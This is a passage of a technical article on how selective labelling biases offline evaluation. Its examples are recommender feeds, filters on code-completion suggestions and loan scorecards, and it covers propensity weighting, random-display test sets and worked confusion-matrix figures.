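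To fill the matrix of users and videos, the researchers looked for users and videos with many viewings in common in the summer of 2020. They then changed the app's recommendation rule so that, over 15 days, each user's feed showed the selected videos that user had not yet seen. The labels come from watching time because users press the Like button too rarely. A user-video pair is positive if the user watched for more than twice the video's length, which Kuaishou's analysts regard as a strong sign of preference, and negative otherwise. Under this strict cutoff, someone who enjoyed a video and watched it once to the end counts as a negative.

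Gao and colleagues admit that choosing videos many people had already watched favours popular ones. They compared six features of their users and six of their videos with those of the whole platform and found no significant differences, but none of the video features, such as the class of background music, measures popularity.

### Hiding labels on purpose

Gao and colleagues then hid part of the matrix and tested the same eight methods on the rest. They kept 10 to 90 percent of the pairs, in steps of 10 points, under three display rules. Random display picks pairs by chance. Popularity-led display gives the k-th most popular video a weight of 1/√k, so the most popular video is about 58 times as likely to be drawn first as the least popular. Positivity-led display picks videos in proportion to how many users liked them in the larger, sparser Kuaishou dataset that the methods were trained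 on.

The methods were conversational recommenders, which in each turn either ask about a topic (such as sport) or recommend ten videos. A simulated user answers according to the labels, and the conversation fails if the user has not accepted a video after 15 turns. Four of the methods were published models and four were simple rules, such as always recommending the most popular videos.

When each conversation had a single right answer, the ranking of the eight methods stayed the same under random display. Under popularity-led display, the rule that recommends popular videos looked good when few labels were visible and got worse as more appeared. The rule that recommends widely liked videos and EAR, one of the published models, did the same under positivity-led display. A method therefore gains an unfair advantage when it favours the same items as the system that collected the labels.

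Rankings were much less stable in the more realistic version, in which a user accepts any video they like. The table shows in how many of the nine test sets a method's rank by success rate differed from its rank on the full data. The number after each arrow is the same count after Gao and colleagues filled in the hidden labels with a model's estimates. The totals are sums of their counts.

| Method | Random display | Popularity-led | Positivity-led |
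|---|---|---|---|
| Max Entropy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Abs Greedy | 3 → 0 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| CRM | 5 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| EAR | 7 → 5 | 7 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| Recommends popular videos | 1 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| Recommends widely liked videos | 2 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| Recommends random videos | 3 → 8 | 9 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| Alternates questions and random videos | 7 → 5 | 7 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| Total, of 72 | 28 → 26 | 41 → 38 | 34 → 34 |

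Filling in the labels restored the ranks of CRM and Abs Greedy under random display but worsened the ranks of two simple rules, which had been mostly correct, so the total number of wrong ranks hardly changed. The filled-in labels did more harm when methods were ranked by the average number of turns they needed, raising the number of wrong ranks under random display from 44 to 60 of 72. Gao and colleagues think the methods are so close on this measure that errors in the estimated labels hide the differences. The counts do not show how many places a method moved, and swapping two nearly equal methods matters little.

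Ranks changed even under random display because a simulated user with few visible likes answers "no" to most questions, which wastes turns. CRM asked a question in 81.7 percent of its turns and Max Entropy in 66.5 percent, so scarce labels hurt CRM more. A random sample gives a fair estimate of averages over pairs, but not of a score that depends on each user's total number of likes.

### Why F1 can rise while accuracy falls

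Scores from a confusion matrix are averages over user-video pairs, or ratios of such averages, so hiding pairs at random leaves the scores about the same, but showing some kinds of pairs more often than others changes them. In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, half involve popular videos. The app shows a popular pair with probability 0.8, and users like 60 percent of these. It shows an unpopular pair with probability 0.2, and users like 10 percent of these. A model predicts "like" for every popular pair and "dislike" for every unpopular one.

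| | Popular, liked (TP) | Popular, disliked (FP) | Unpopular, liked (FN) | Unpopular, disliked (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 |
| Shown pairs, on average | 240 | 160 | 10 | 90 |

| Score | All 1,000 pairs | The 500 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.660 |
| Precision, "like" | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Recall, "like" | 0.857 | 0.960 |
| F1, "like" | 0.706 | 0.738 |
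| F1, "dislike" | 0.783 | 0.514 |
| Macro F1 | 0.744 | 0.626 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.660 |

The model is correct on 60 percent of the popular pairs and 90 percent of the unpopular ones. Popular pairs are half of the whole set but 80 percent of the shown pairs, so accuracy falls towards 60 percent. F1 for "like" leaves out the true negatives, which make up most of the unpopular half, but includes that half's missed likes. Display hides four fifths of those missed likes but only one fifth of the true and false positives, so recall looks better than it is and F1 rises. Macro F1 falls because it also includes the F1 for "dislike", which drops sharply when true negatives are hidden.

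The display rule can also change which model has higher accuracy. Suppose another model correctly classifies 70 percent of the popular pairs and 75 percent of the unpopular ones. Its accuracy is higher than the first model's on the shown pairs (0.71 versus 0.66) but lower on all pairs (0.725 versus 0.75).

### Weighting each label by its propensity

A developer who knows the probability that each pair was shown (its propensity) can correct for the hidden pairs by weighting each label by 1 divided by its propensity. This is called inverse propensity weighting. For example, a shown pair with a propensity of 0.2 counts five times, because it stands for itself and four hidden pairs.

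| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown pairs | 240 | 160 | 10 | 90 |
| Propensity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted count | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 |

The weighted counts match the confusion matrix for all 1,000 pairs, so every score computed from them is the true one. A pair with propensity P appears a share P of the time and counts 1/P when it does, so it counts as 1 on average. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) prove this result in *Recommendations as Treatments* for any measure that is an average over pairs. F1 is a ratio of such averages, so it is slightly off in small samples even if each weighted count is right on average.

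They also tested the method on film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings in the public MovieLens dataset with estimates, treated the completed set as the truth, and then revealed about 5 percent of it, mostly high ratings. One deliberately flawed predictor mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. Their true mean errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. On the revealed ratings the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked better, because hardly any one-star ratings were visible. Weighting the revealed ratings gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

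To compute accuracy, one can divide by the number of all pairs or by the sum of the weights. The second option gives the self-normalised estimate, which is slightly biased but usually less noisy. The choice doesn't affect F1, because the total cancels.

### Where the weights fail

Every pair must have some chance of being shown. If the app in the example never showed unpopular videos, the weighted counts would be 300, 200, 0 and 0, giving an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. Recommenders that always show their top choices have this problem. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), methods that rely on some randomness in what the system showed are severely biased when there was none.

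Tiny propensities are nearly as bad. Suppose the app shows unpopular pairs with probability 0.002, so each one that appears gets a weight of 500. The weighted number of missed likes is still 50 on average. But in about 90 percent of samples, none of the 50 missed likes appears and the estimate is 0. In the rest, it is at least 500. The estimated F1 for "like" would be either about 0.75 or at most 0.46, never near the true 0.706.

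A common remedy is to cap the weights. In the original example, a cap of 3 instead of 5 makes the unpopular pairs count as 30 missed likes and 270 true negatives. The self-normalised accuracy is then 0.713, the F1 for "like" 0.723 and the macro F1 0.712, all between the uncorrected and true scores. Capping makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample but also biases them, as *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also notes.

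That paper also describes doubly robust methods, which combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing labels. Suppose the model predicts that users like 8 percent of the unpopular pairs, which makes 40 missed likes in 500. For the 100 pairs that were shown, it predicts 8 likes, but users liked 10. The 2 extra likes get a weight of 5, which adds 10 to the 40 and gives the correct total of 50. More accurate predictions leave smaller errors to multiply by the weights, so the estimate varies less.

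Usually, though, the developer does not know the propensities. Many studies of clicks assume that they follow a power law in the item's popularity, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that results depend heavily on how accurate they are. Schnabel and colleagues instead estimated the propensity of each rating value, by

P(shown | rating) = P(rating | shown) × P(shown) / P(rating).

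The last term is the share of each rating among all pairs, so estimating it requires a small sample of pairs displayed at random. In their MovieLens simulation, using the estimated weights was never worse than using none. But display in the simulation depended only on the rating, as the formula assumes.

Such weights can make the estimates worse if display depends on something else. In the invented example, users like 35 percent of all pairs and 50 percent of the shown ones, and the app shows half of the pairs. The formula gives a propensity of 0.714 for liked pairs and 0.385 for disliked ones, so the weights are 1.4 and 2.6. The weighted counts are 336, 416, 14 and 234, which give an accuracy of 0.57 and an F1 for "like" of 0.61. The true values are 0.75 and 0.71, so both estimates are further off than the unweighted 0.66 and 0.74. Checking the sum of the weights and the share of likes would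 not reveal the error, because the weights add up to 1,000, the number of pairs, and the share is the correct 35 percent.

*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) addresses this case with propensities that depend on both the item and the rating. These propensities would still not account for an unrecorded cause of display, which makes the labels missing not at random. *PUID* (2026) describes one response, which is to assume a limit on how far the true weights can be from the estimated ones. This gives a range of possible scores and depends on choosing a believable limit. Lenders who reweight the records of accepted applicants face the same difficulty.

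Clicks also create a problem because a missing click does not always mean a dislike. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models a click as requiring both display and interest. If the app in the example recorded only likes, and the developer counted every other pair as a dislike, the false positives would rise to 260 and F1 for "like" would drop to 0.64. Known propensities correct this too. Weighting the 240 and 10 recorded likes gives 300 and 50, and subtracting these from the 500 pairs in each half gives the number of dislikes.

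### Test sets built from random display

A developer who can show items at random needs no weights, because every pair has the same propensity. The main public test sets collected this way differ greatly in size.

The Yahoo set comes from Marlin and colleagues' survey of radio listeners, each of whom rated ten random songs. Schnabel and colleagues built the Coat set by asking paid workers to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers had picked at random. For *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), Kuaishou replaced some videos in people's normal feeds with random ones from 22 April to 8 May 2022, without telling them.

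| Test set | Users | Items | Labels | Share of pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, random songs | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | 1% |
| Coat, random coats | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | 5.3% |
| KuaiRand, random videos | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | at most 0.6% |
| KuaiRec, nearly complete | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 | 99.6% |

*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, warns that 10 or 16 random items may not capture a person's tastes, which makes scores on Yahoo and Coat noisy. Some scores are affected more than others. Accuracy over all 54,000 Yahoo ratings is precise, but if a listener likes one song in ten, there is a 35 percent chance that they like none of their ten random songs, which leaves their recall undefined. Researchers also use part of the random sample to estimate propensities. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* sets aside 5 percent of Yahoo's random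 ratings and 20 percent of Coat's for this, which leaves only about 3,700 Coat ratings for the test.

The users in these datasets are not a random sample, even though the items they saw were chosen at random. Marlin and colleagues' listeners volunteered by clicking a link, and the 5,400 in the test set had each already rated at least ten of the songs. The Yahoo songs all had at least 500 existing ratings. KuaiRand leaves out anyone who saw fewer than ten random videos. These sets are unbiased for fairly active users, and in Yahoo's case for fairly well-known songs.

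In *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the Coat dataset to measure how much the choice of test labels matters for one classifier that predicted whether a person would give a coat four or five stars.

| Test labels | F1 | Recall | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coats | 0.332 | 0.221 | 0.791 |
| Coats people chose to look at | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.751 |
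| Chosen coats, inverse propensity weights | 0.308 | 0.202 | 0.760 |
| Chosen coats, stratified by propensity | 0.349 | 0.234 | 0.760 |
| Chosen coats, Khatami and colleagues' method | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.772 |

As in the invented example, recall and F1 for the positive class are much too high on the self-selected items, while another score falls. All three corrections bring F1 to within 0.024 of its value on random coats. Khatami and colleagues' method resamples the data until liking a coat depends as little as possible on its propensity, given the other features. It does no better than plain stratification on F1, but its area under the curve is closer to the value on random coats. With 290 people and no error bars, it is hard to say which correction is best, though each is clearly better than no correction.

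### Ranking models on ordinary logs

Most researchers have no random or complete labels, so they hide a few recorded interactions and test whether a recommender predicts them. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared this practice with testing on KuaiRec's nearly complete labels. They trained 123 configurations of 45 models and ranked them twice, once on interactions held out from the larger, sparser Kuaishou set and once on the nearly complete labels.

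Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of models they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Every version of the usual test had a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59. If ties are ignored, the two rankings agreed on about 20 to 40 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Changing the list length, the cutoff for a positive label or the set of candidate videos never made τ positive.

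The best model on the complete matrix came 35th under one of the least bad versions of the usual test, with a score of 0.0. Almost none of the 20 videos it ranked highest for each user were among the hidden positives. The recommendations may still have been good. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explains that tests usually count unlabelled items as irrelevant, so a recommender gets no credit for a good item that has no label. The paper uses language models to infer the missing preferences. Whether this helps needs testing, since the model-based estimates in the KuaiRec experiment restored few rankings.

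Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the reversal. It may have arisen partly because they treated watching times as ratings for some models, or because their KuaiRec test ignored the order of events. The complete matrix is also an imperfect reference. It leans towards popular videos, and the third-best model on it uses only averages for each user and each video. On film ratings from MovieLens, where the reference was a pool of judgements by 51 users, τ was mostly positive but never above 0.43. A ranking from ordinary logs is therefore weak evidence about which model users would prefer, and on some data it can favour the models they would like less.

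### Using a small random sample to correct later scores

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses KuaiRand to compare the normal feed with the random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched on average 33.6 percent of a video in the normal feed and 13.3 percent of an inserted one, with the watching time for each viewing capped at the video's length. About 27 percent of the gap in average watching time for the 38 video categories comes from differences in how often the app showed each video, and the rest comes from people watching the same videos for longer in the normal feed.

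This is a problem for propensities based on popularity alone, which can correct only for how often a video appears. Part of the larger share presumably arises because the recommender matches videos to the people likely to watch them, and correcting for that would require a propensity for each user and video. Part may also arise because an unrelated video in the feed surprises users. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to separate these causes.

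They also tried a simpler correction. For each category, they measured the gap in average watching time between the normal feed and the random insertions from 22 to 30 April, then added it to the normal feed's average for 1 to 8 May. The corrected averages were off by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.053 with one correction for all categories. The method needs only a recent random sample, not propensities, and it works only while the gap stays about the same. To correct F1 instead of average watching time, an operator would have to measure how display changes each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, which takes enough random displays to include some of the model's rarest errors.

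## Code suggestions: a filter tested on what it let through

When a programmer pauses, a coding assistant in the editor uses a language model to suggest the next few words or lines. The programmer can press Tab to insert them or keep typing to ignore them. The editor logs the choice, so every suggestion shown produces a feedback label, "accept" or "reject". Most labels are rejections. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that users of JetBrains code editors accept about 31 percent of the completions they see.

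Unwanted suggestions distract people and waste computing time, so several companies train a second, much smaller model on the log. It estimates the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, and the assistant shows the suggestion only if this chance is above a threshold. According to Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, the 2022 version of GitHub's assistant Copilot had such a filter with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. A filter can run before the language model, which saves the computation needed to generate the suggestion, or afterwards, when it can also use the suggestion as an input. In either case, a blocked suggestion never gets a label.

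### A filter trained on 2,318 suggestions

In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) built a filter that runs before the language model and does not read the code. They logged 2,318 suggestions in an academic research centre where nine developers used the assistant regularly. They counted a suggestion as accepted if the developer inserted it, and as rejected if the developer asked for another or did nothing for 30 seconds. Developers accepted 426 suggestions (18.4 percent).

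The inputs describe the developer's activity minute by minute: typing speed and pauses, lines added, use of undo and quick fixes, warnings and errors in the code, and the share of recent suggestions accepted. That share was the strongest predictor. Because rejections outnumber acceptances by 4.4 to 1, Al Awad and colleagues weighted the two classes differently in training so that the model would not learn to always predict "reject". They then chose a low threshold, 0.10, because they considered hiding a useful suggestion much worse than showing a useless one.

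They tested the filter on 464 suggestions that they had kept out of training. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Shown | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepted | 82 | 3 | 85 |
| Developer rejected | 221 | 158 | 379 |

| Score | Filter | Show everything | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.517 | 0.183 | 0.817 |
| F1, "accept" | 0.423 | 0.310 | 0 |
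| F1, "reject" | 0.585 | 0 | 0.899 |
| Macro F1 | 0.504 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The filter has far lower accuracy than switching the assistant off. Al Awad and colleagues say they did not try to optimise accuracy or F1, which was sensible given the counts. The filter hides 158 unwanted suggestions and 3 useful ones, so it is better than showing everything unless losing a useful suggestion is as bad as seeing about 53 useless ones.

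That figure is uncertain because it depends on only three cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of useful suggestions blocked runs from about 1 to 10 percent, and at 10 percent the break-even point would fall to about 19. The test suggestions were also a random fifth of the log, so the same developers appear in training and testing. JetBrains avoided this overlap in one of its datasets by testing on users it had not trained on.

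### What happened when the filter went live

After Al Awad and colleagues switched the filter on, it blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 suggestions. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4 to 34.2 percent. The number of accepted suggestions per 100 requests also rose, from 18.4 to 22.2. Blocking alone could not have caused this second increase, because it only removes suggestions.

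Developers had accepted 82 of the 303 test suggestions that the filter let through, or 27.1 percent, which suggests that blocking alone explains roughly 9 of the 16 points of improvement. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods without assigning developers at random, and they acknowledge that growing familiarity with the tool or a change of tasks may have contributed. Developers who are interrupted less often may also become more receptive to suggestions, which would be a real benefit of the filter.

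Nobody knows how many of the 768 blocked suggestions the developers would have accepted, so recall for "accept" on the live data could be anywhere from 39 percent (if all of them) to 100 percent (if none).

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A 2023 study of Copilot, summarised by de Moor and colleagues, reported a filter that could hide 25 percent of generated suggestions, and users would have rejected 95 percent of those hidden. To know what users would have done, the researchers had to apply the filter afterwards to suggestions that users had seen. At Copilot's 2022 acceptance rate of 27.5 percent, the filter would hide about 4.5 percent of the suggestions users would have accepted (0.25 × 0.05 / 0.275). But Copilot already had its 11-input filter in 2022, so the log probably lacked the suggestions that filter had blocked.

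The acceptance rate is also a poor goal for the assistant as a whole. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that programmers accept 60 percent of suggestions that are 10 characters long and 20 percent of those that are 200 characters long. The short ones have three times the acceptance rate but save an average of 6 characters of typing per suggestion shown, compared with 40 for the long ones. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

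JetBrains found hints of the same trade-off when it randomly assigned users to versions with and without a filter. With the filter, acceptance rates rose by 33 to 48 percent in relative terms, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent. The fall was not statistically significant in any of the three languages, each with fewer than 300 users.

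### Scoring a filter on its own output

Once a filter is live, the log contains only the suggestions the filter let through. In an invented set of 1,000 suggestions, the programmer would accept 184. The filter shows 175 of these and 490 of the other 816.

| Score | All 1,000 suggestions | The 665 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of "accept" | 0.184 | 0.263 |
| Accuracy | 0.501 | 0.263 |
| Precision, "accept" | 0.263 | 0.263 |
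| Recall, "accept" | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| F1, "accept" | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| F1, "reject" | 0.566 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.489 | 0.208 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.500 |

On the right, the filter is a constant classifier, because the log contains only suggestions for which it predicted "accept". The 9 useful suggestions it blocked are missing, so its recall is 100 percent by construction. The 326 useless ones it blocked are also missing, so it gets no credit for blocking them, which is its main job. Precision is the only score in the table that doesn't change when the blocked suggestions are left out.

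The two F1 figures for "accept" are close only by coincidence. When a filter is scored only on the suggestions it showed, its F1 for "accept" is always 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of those suggestions that users accept. Its balanced accuracy is always 0.5, whether the filter is excellent or worse than chance.

A filter can do worse than chance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, tested a filter that a large technology company had in production, using the last 13,248 of 66,239 logged suggestions. It would have passed only 15 percent of the accepted suggestions but 38 percent of the rejected ones. Its F1 for "accept" was 0.064. Judging by the published scores, developers accepted roughly 9.5 percent of the suggestions, so always predicting "accept" would have given an F1 of about 0.17. The log must have contained many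 suggestions that this filter would have blocked, because otherwise its recall would have been 1 and the test would have missed the problem.

### Choosing the next filter from the old filter's log

Suppose a developer now trains and tests a replacement on the 665 logged suggestions. Prevalence has risen from 18 to 26 percent, and that rise alone would lift the F1 of a classifier with the old filter's true error rates from 0.41 to 0.52. Such shifts can be large. In JetBrains' data for the programming language Kotlin, there are 11.5 negative labels per positive one for the model that acts before generation, but only 2.5 for the model that acts afterwards. Always predicting "accept" would get an F1 of 0.15 on the former data and 0.44 on the latter.

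More seriously, the old filter's decisions have removed whole kinds of case from the log. Suppose it blocked most suggestions that came while the programmer was typing fast. The log then has few examples of fast typing, and the replacement cannot learn that this is a bad time to interrupt. In this invented comparison, the replacement does well on the log, but among the suggestions that the old filter blocked, it shows 250 of the 326 useless ones and 5 of the 9 useful ones.

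| | Old filter | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| *On the 665 logged suggestions* | | |
| Useful suggestions shown | 175 of 175 | 160 of 175 |
| Useless suggestions shown | 490 of 490 | 300 of 490 |
| F1, "accept" | 0.417 | 0.504 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.651 |
| *On all 1,000 suggestions* | | |
| Useful suggestions shown | 175 of 184 | 165 of 184 |
| Useless suggestions shown | 490 of 816 | 550 of 816 |
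| F1, "accept" | 0.412 | 0.367 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.611 |

The replacement scores better on the log, although it would show fewer useful suggestions and more useless ones. The test would be fair if the company kept the old filter running and put the new one behind it, because the log would then represent exactly the suggestions that the new filter would receive. But the company could then never recover the useful suggestions that the old filter blocks.

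De Moor and colleagues do not trust such logs for training. To get labels without this bias, JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters for some users. This harms those users so much that the training set for the post-generation model stays small.

### Types of feedback loop

A filter that shapes the data for its successor creates a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five loops by what a system's decision changes. The last column applies this scheme to a code filter.

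| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Code filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up on speech recognition that misunderstands them | Developers who see poor suggestions uninstall the assistant |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Developers learn to pause and wait for suggestions |
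| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | The acceptance ratio counts only suggestions the filter showed |
| ML model | The data for training or testing | Police record crime only where they patrol | Blocked suggestions get no label |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Fewer interruptions make a developer more willing to accept |

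Several feedback loops can run at once. The strongest input to Al Awad and colleagues' filter is the developer's recent acceptance ratio, so a run of rejections could lead the filter to block more suggestions, leaving the developer few chances to raise the ratio again. In another trial, JetBrains' filter blocked about 20 percent of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent, because users gave the assistant more occasions to make suggestions.

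Researchers rarely test for these effects. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model. Their own search began with 347 papers and ended with 24 that tried a remedy over repeated rounds of retraining or in live use. Retraining can also be frequent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model and collect the data for the next step.

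### Retraining on accepted cases only

A company might hope that repeated retraining will shrink the errors, and a theorem supports this hope when the labels are complete. If people's behaviour responds only mildly to changes in the model, and the training loss is smooth and curved enough, repeated retraining converges to a *stable solution*, a model that is the best possible one for the data it leads to. Further retraining then leaves the model unchanged.

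Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails if a threshold decides who gets a label and the developer fits the model only to the accepted cases. One round of such retraining can move the model's parameters as far from the correct update as their permitted range allows. The proof is the earlier repayment example, in which refitting on accepted people pushes the weight to its maximum instead of 0, so a larger permitted maximum means a larger error. Nobody's behaviour changes in the example, so the selection of labels alone causes the failure.

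This is a worst case, and a code filter trained on its own log may not do as badly. But the result means that retraining more times, or on more data of the same kind, does not protect against this failure.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead keep the rejected cases in the training data. For each one, the developer specifies the lowest and highest plausible probability of a positive label, and the training loss uses a smooth upper bound on the worst case within that range. The distance between the resulting model and the stable solution is bounded, and the bound is tighter when the ranges are narrow and there are few rejected cases. To narrow the ranges, the developer has to assume how quickly the probability can change between similar cases. The developer cannot estimate this from accepted cases alone, so in one experiment the researchers used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

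### Showing a random share of what the filter blocks

A random sample is also the standard remedy in industry. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich advises developers of spam filters and similar systems to exempt 1 percent of all traffic from the filter. A filter that would otherwise block 75 percent of the bad cases still blocks at least 74 percent, and the exempt cases provide clean training data.

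Exempting a code suggestion from the filter affects users only if the filter would have blocked it. In the invented example, scaled up to a million suggestions, the filter blocks 335,000, and exempting 1 percent of those shows users 3,350 more suggestions. Users accept about 90 of them and reject the other 3,260, which adds 0.7 percent to the 490,000 useless suggestions they already see.

The sample makes recall measurable. Let S be the number of shown suggestions that users accepted, B the number the filter blocked, and n the size of the random sample from B, of which users accept a. Then

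missed suggestions M ≈ B × a/n, and recall ≈ S / (S + M).

Here M is about 335,000 × 90/3,350 = 9,000, and recall is 175,000/184,000 = 0.951. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) uses the same approach for document searches, sampling both the documents that a search returned and those it left out. For a code assistant, only the blocked suggestions need to be sampled, because those it showed already have labels. The recall estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio, but the bias is negligible with this many cases.

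The precision depends mainly on a, the number of blocked suggestions that users turn out to want. With recall R, the 95 percent margin is roughly

1.96 × R(1 − R) / √a.

In the example, a margin of 2 percentage points requires *a* to be about 21, which means showing users about 770 suggestions that the filter would have blocked. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,100. Ten thousand exempt suggestions would include about 3,350 that the filter would have blocked, which fits Zinkevich's rule of thumb that ten thousand exempt cases are enough to estimate performance quite accurately.

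Small deployments cannot get that many. Al Awad and colleagues' filter blocked 768 suggestions, so a 1 percent sample would be about eight. If users want 2 percent of what the filter blocks, that sample would probably contain none of them. Very strict filters are difficult too, because wanted cases are so rare among the blocked ones. Zinkevich considers the 1 percent sample less practical for training once a filter blocks 95 percent or more of the bad cases, though a smaller share can be enough to measure performance with plenty of traffic.

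A developer can cause fewer unwanted interruptions by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. Suppose that 7 of the 9 useful suggestions blocked per 1,000 are among the 100 that came closest to the threshold, and the other 2 are among the remaining 235. Taking half of the sample from each group gives the same margin of error with about 24 percent fewer unwanted interruptions. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests this kind of stratified sampling for finding what a comment filter missed, and applies it to Reddit. Suggestions in the two groups then have different chances of being shown, so the developer must weight each label by the inverse of its propensity, as with the short videos.

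The random share shows how users would respond to an individual blocked suggestion while the filter handles everything else. To learn how they would behave with no filter at all, a company needs a trial like JetBrains', which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the assistant.

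## Loans: labels only for applicants who were accepted

Lenders use a classifier called a scorecard to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and refuse those who look too risky. They therefore have repayment records only for the people who got a loan. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure how much the missing records distort a scorecard's test results because the online lender Monedo had approved some applicants at random.

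| Group | Applications | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the scorecard | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected by the scorecard | 18,047 | unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The data cover small loans to customers in Spain between 2013 and 2019, and a borrower who fell at least three months behind counts as a defaulter. The random group includes people the scorecard would normally have rejected, so its default rate is an estimate for all applicants. Few researchers have had such a sample. The main precedent is the data set used in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005), which came from a lender that had accepted virtually every applicant.

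### The minority class depends on who got a loan

Defaulters are a minority of the accepted applicants but two thirds of the random group. These default rates alone determine how a classifier that always predicts default, or one that always predicts repayment, would score.

| Score | Always "will repay": accepted | Always "will repay": random | Always "will default": accepted | Always "will default": random |
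|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| F1, default | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| F1, repay | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Minority-class F1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0 |

Among accepted applicants, always predicting "will repay" scores higher on both accuracy and macro F1 than always predicting "will default". In the random group, always predicting "will default" scores higher on both. Minority-class F1 is an even worse guide. Always predicting default catches every defaulter in both groups, yet its minority-class F1 drops from 0.56 among accepted applicants, where default is the rarer class, to 0 in the random group, where repayment is rarer.

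The switch is harder to notice with a less extreme classifier. Suppose a scorecard flags 70 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of repayers in both groups.

| Score | Accepted | Random |
|---|---|---|
| F1, default | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| F1, repay | 0.803 | 0.672 |
| Minority-class F1 | 0.696 | 0.672 |

F1 for default rose by 0.08 and F1 for repayment fell by 0.13, but the two minority-class scores are almost the same. An author should therefore write "F1 for default" and give the default rate in the test set. Code that scores whichever label is rarer is risky, because a lender that changes its cutoff may also change which label that is.

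### How far the estimates missed

Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scorecard on some of the accepted applicants and used several methods to estimate its performance on all applicants. They compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual performance on the random group. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimates for three measures. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the scorecard gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. The last column is for the default rate among the applicants the scorecard ranks as safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent, Monedo's usual range.

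| Way of estimating | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not applicable | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian method | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

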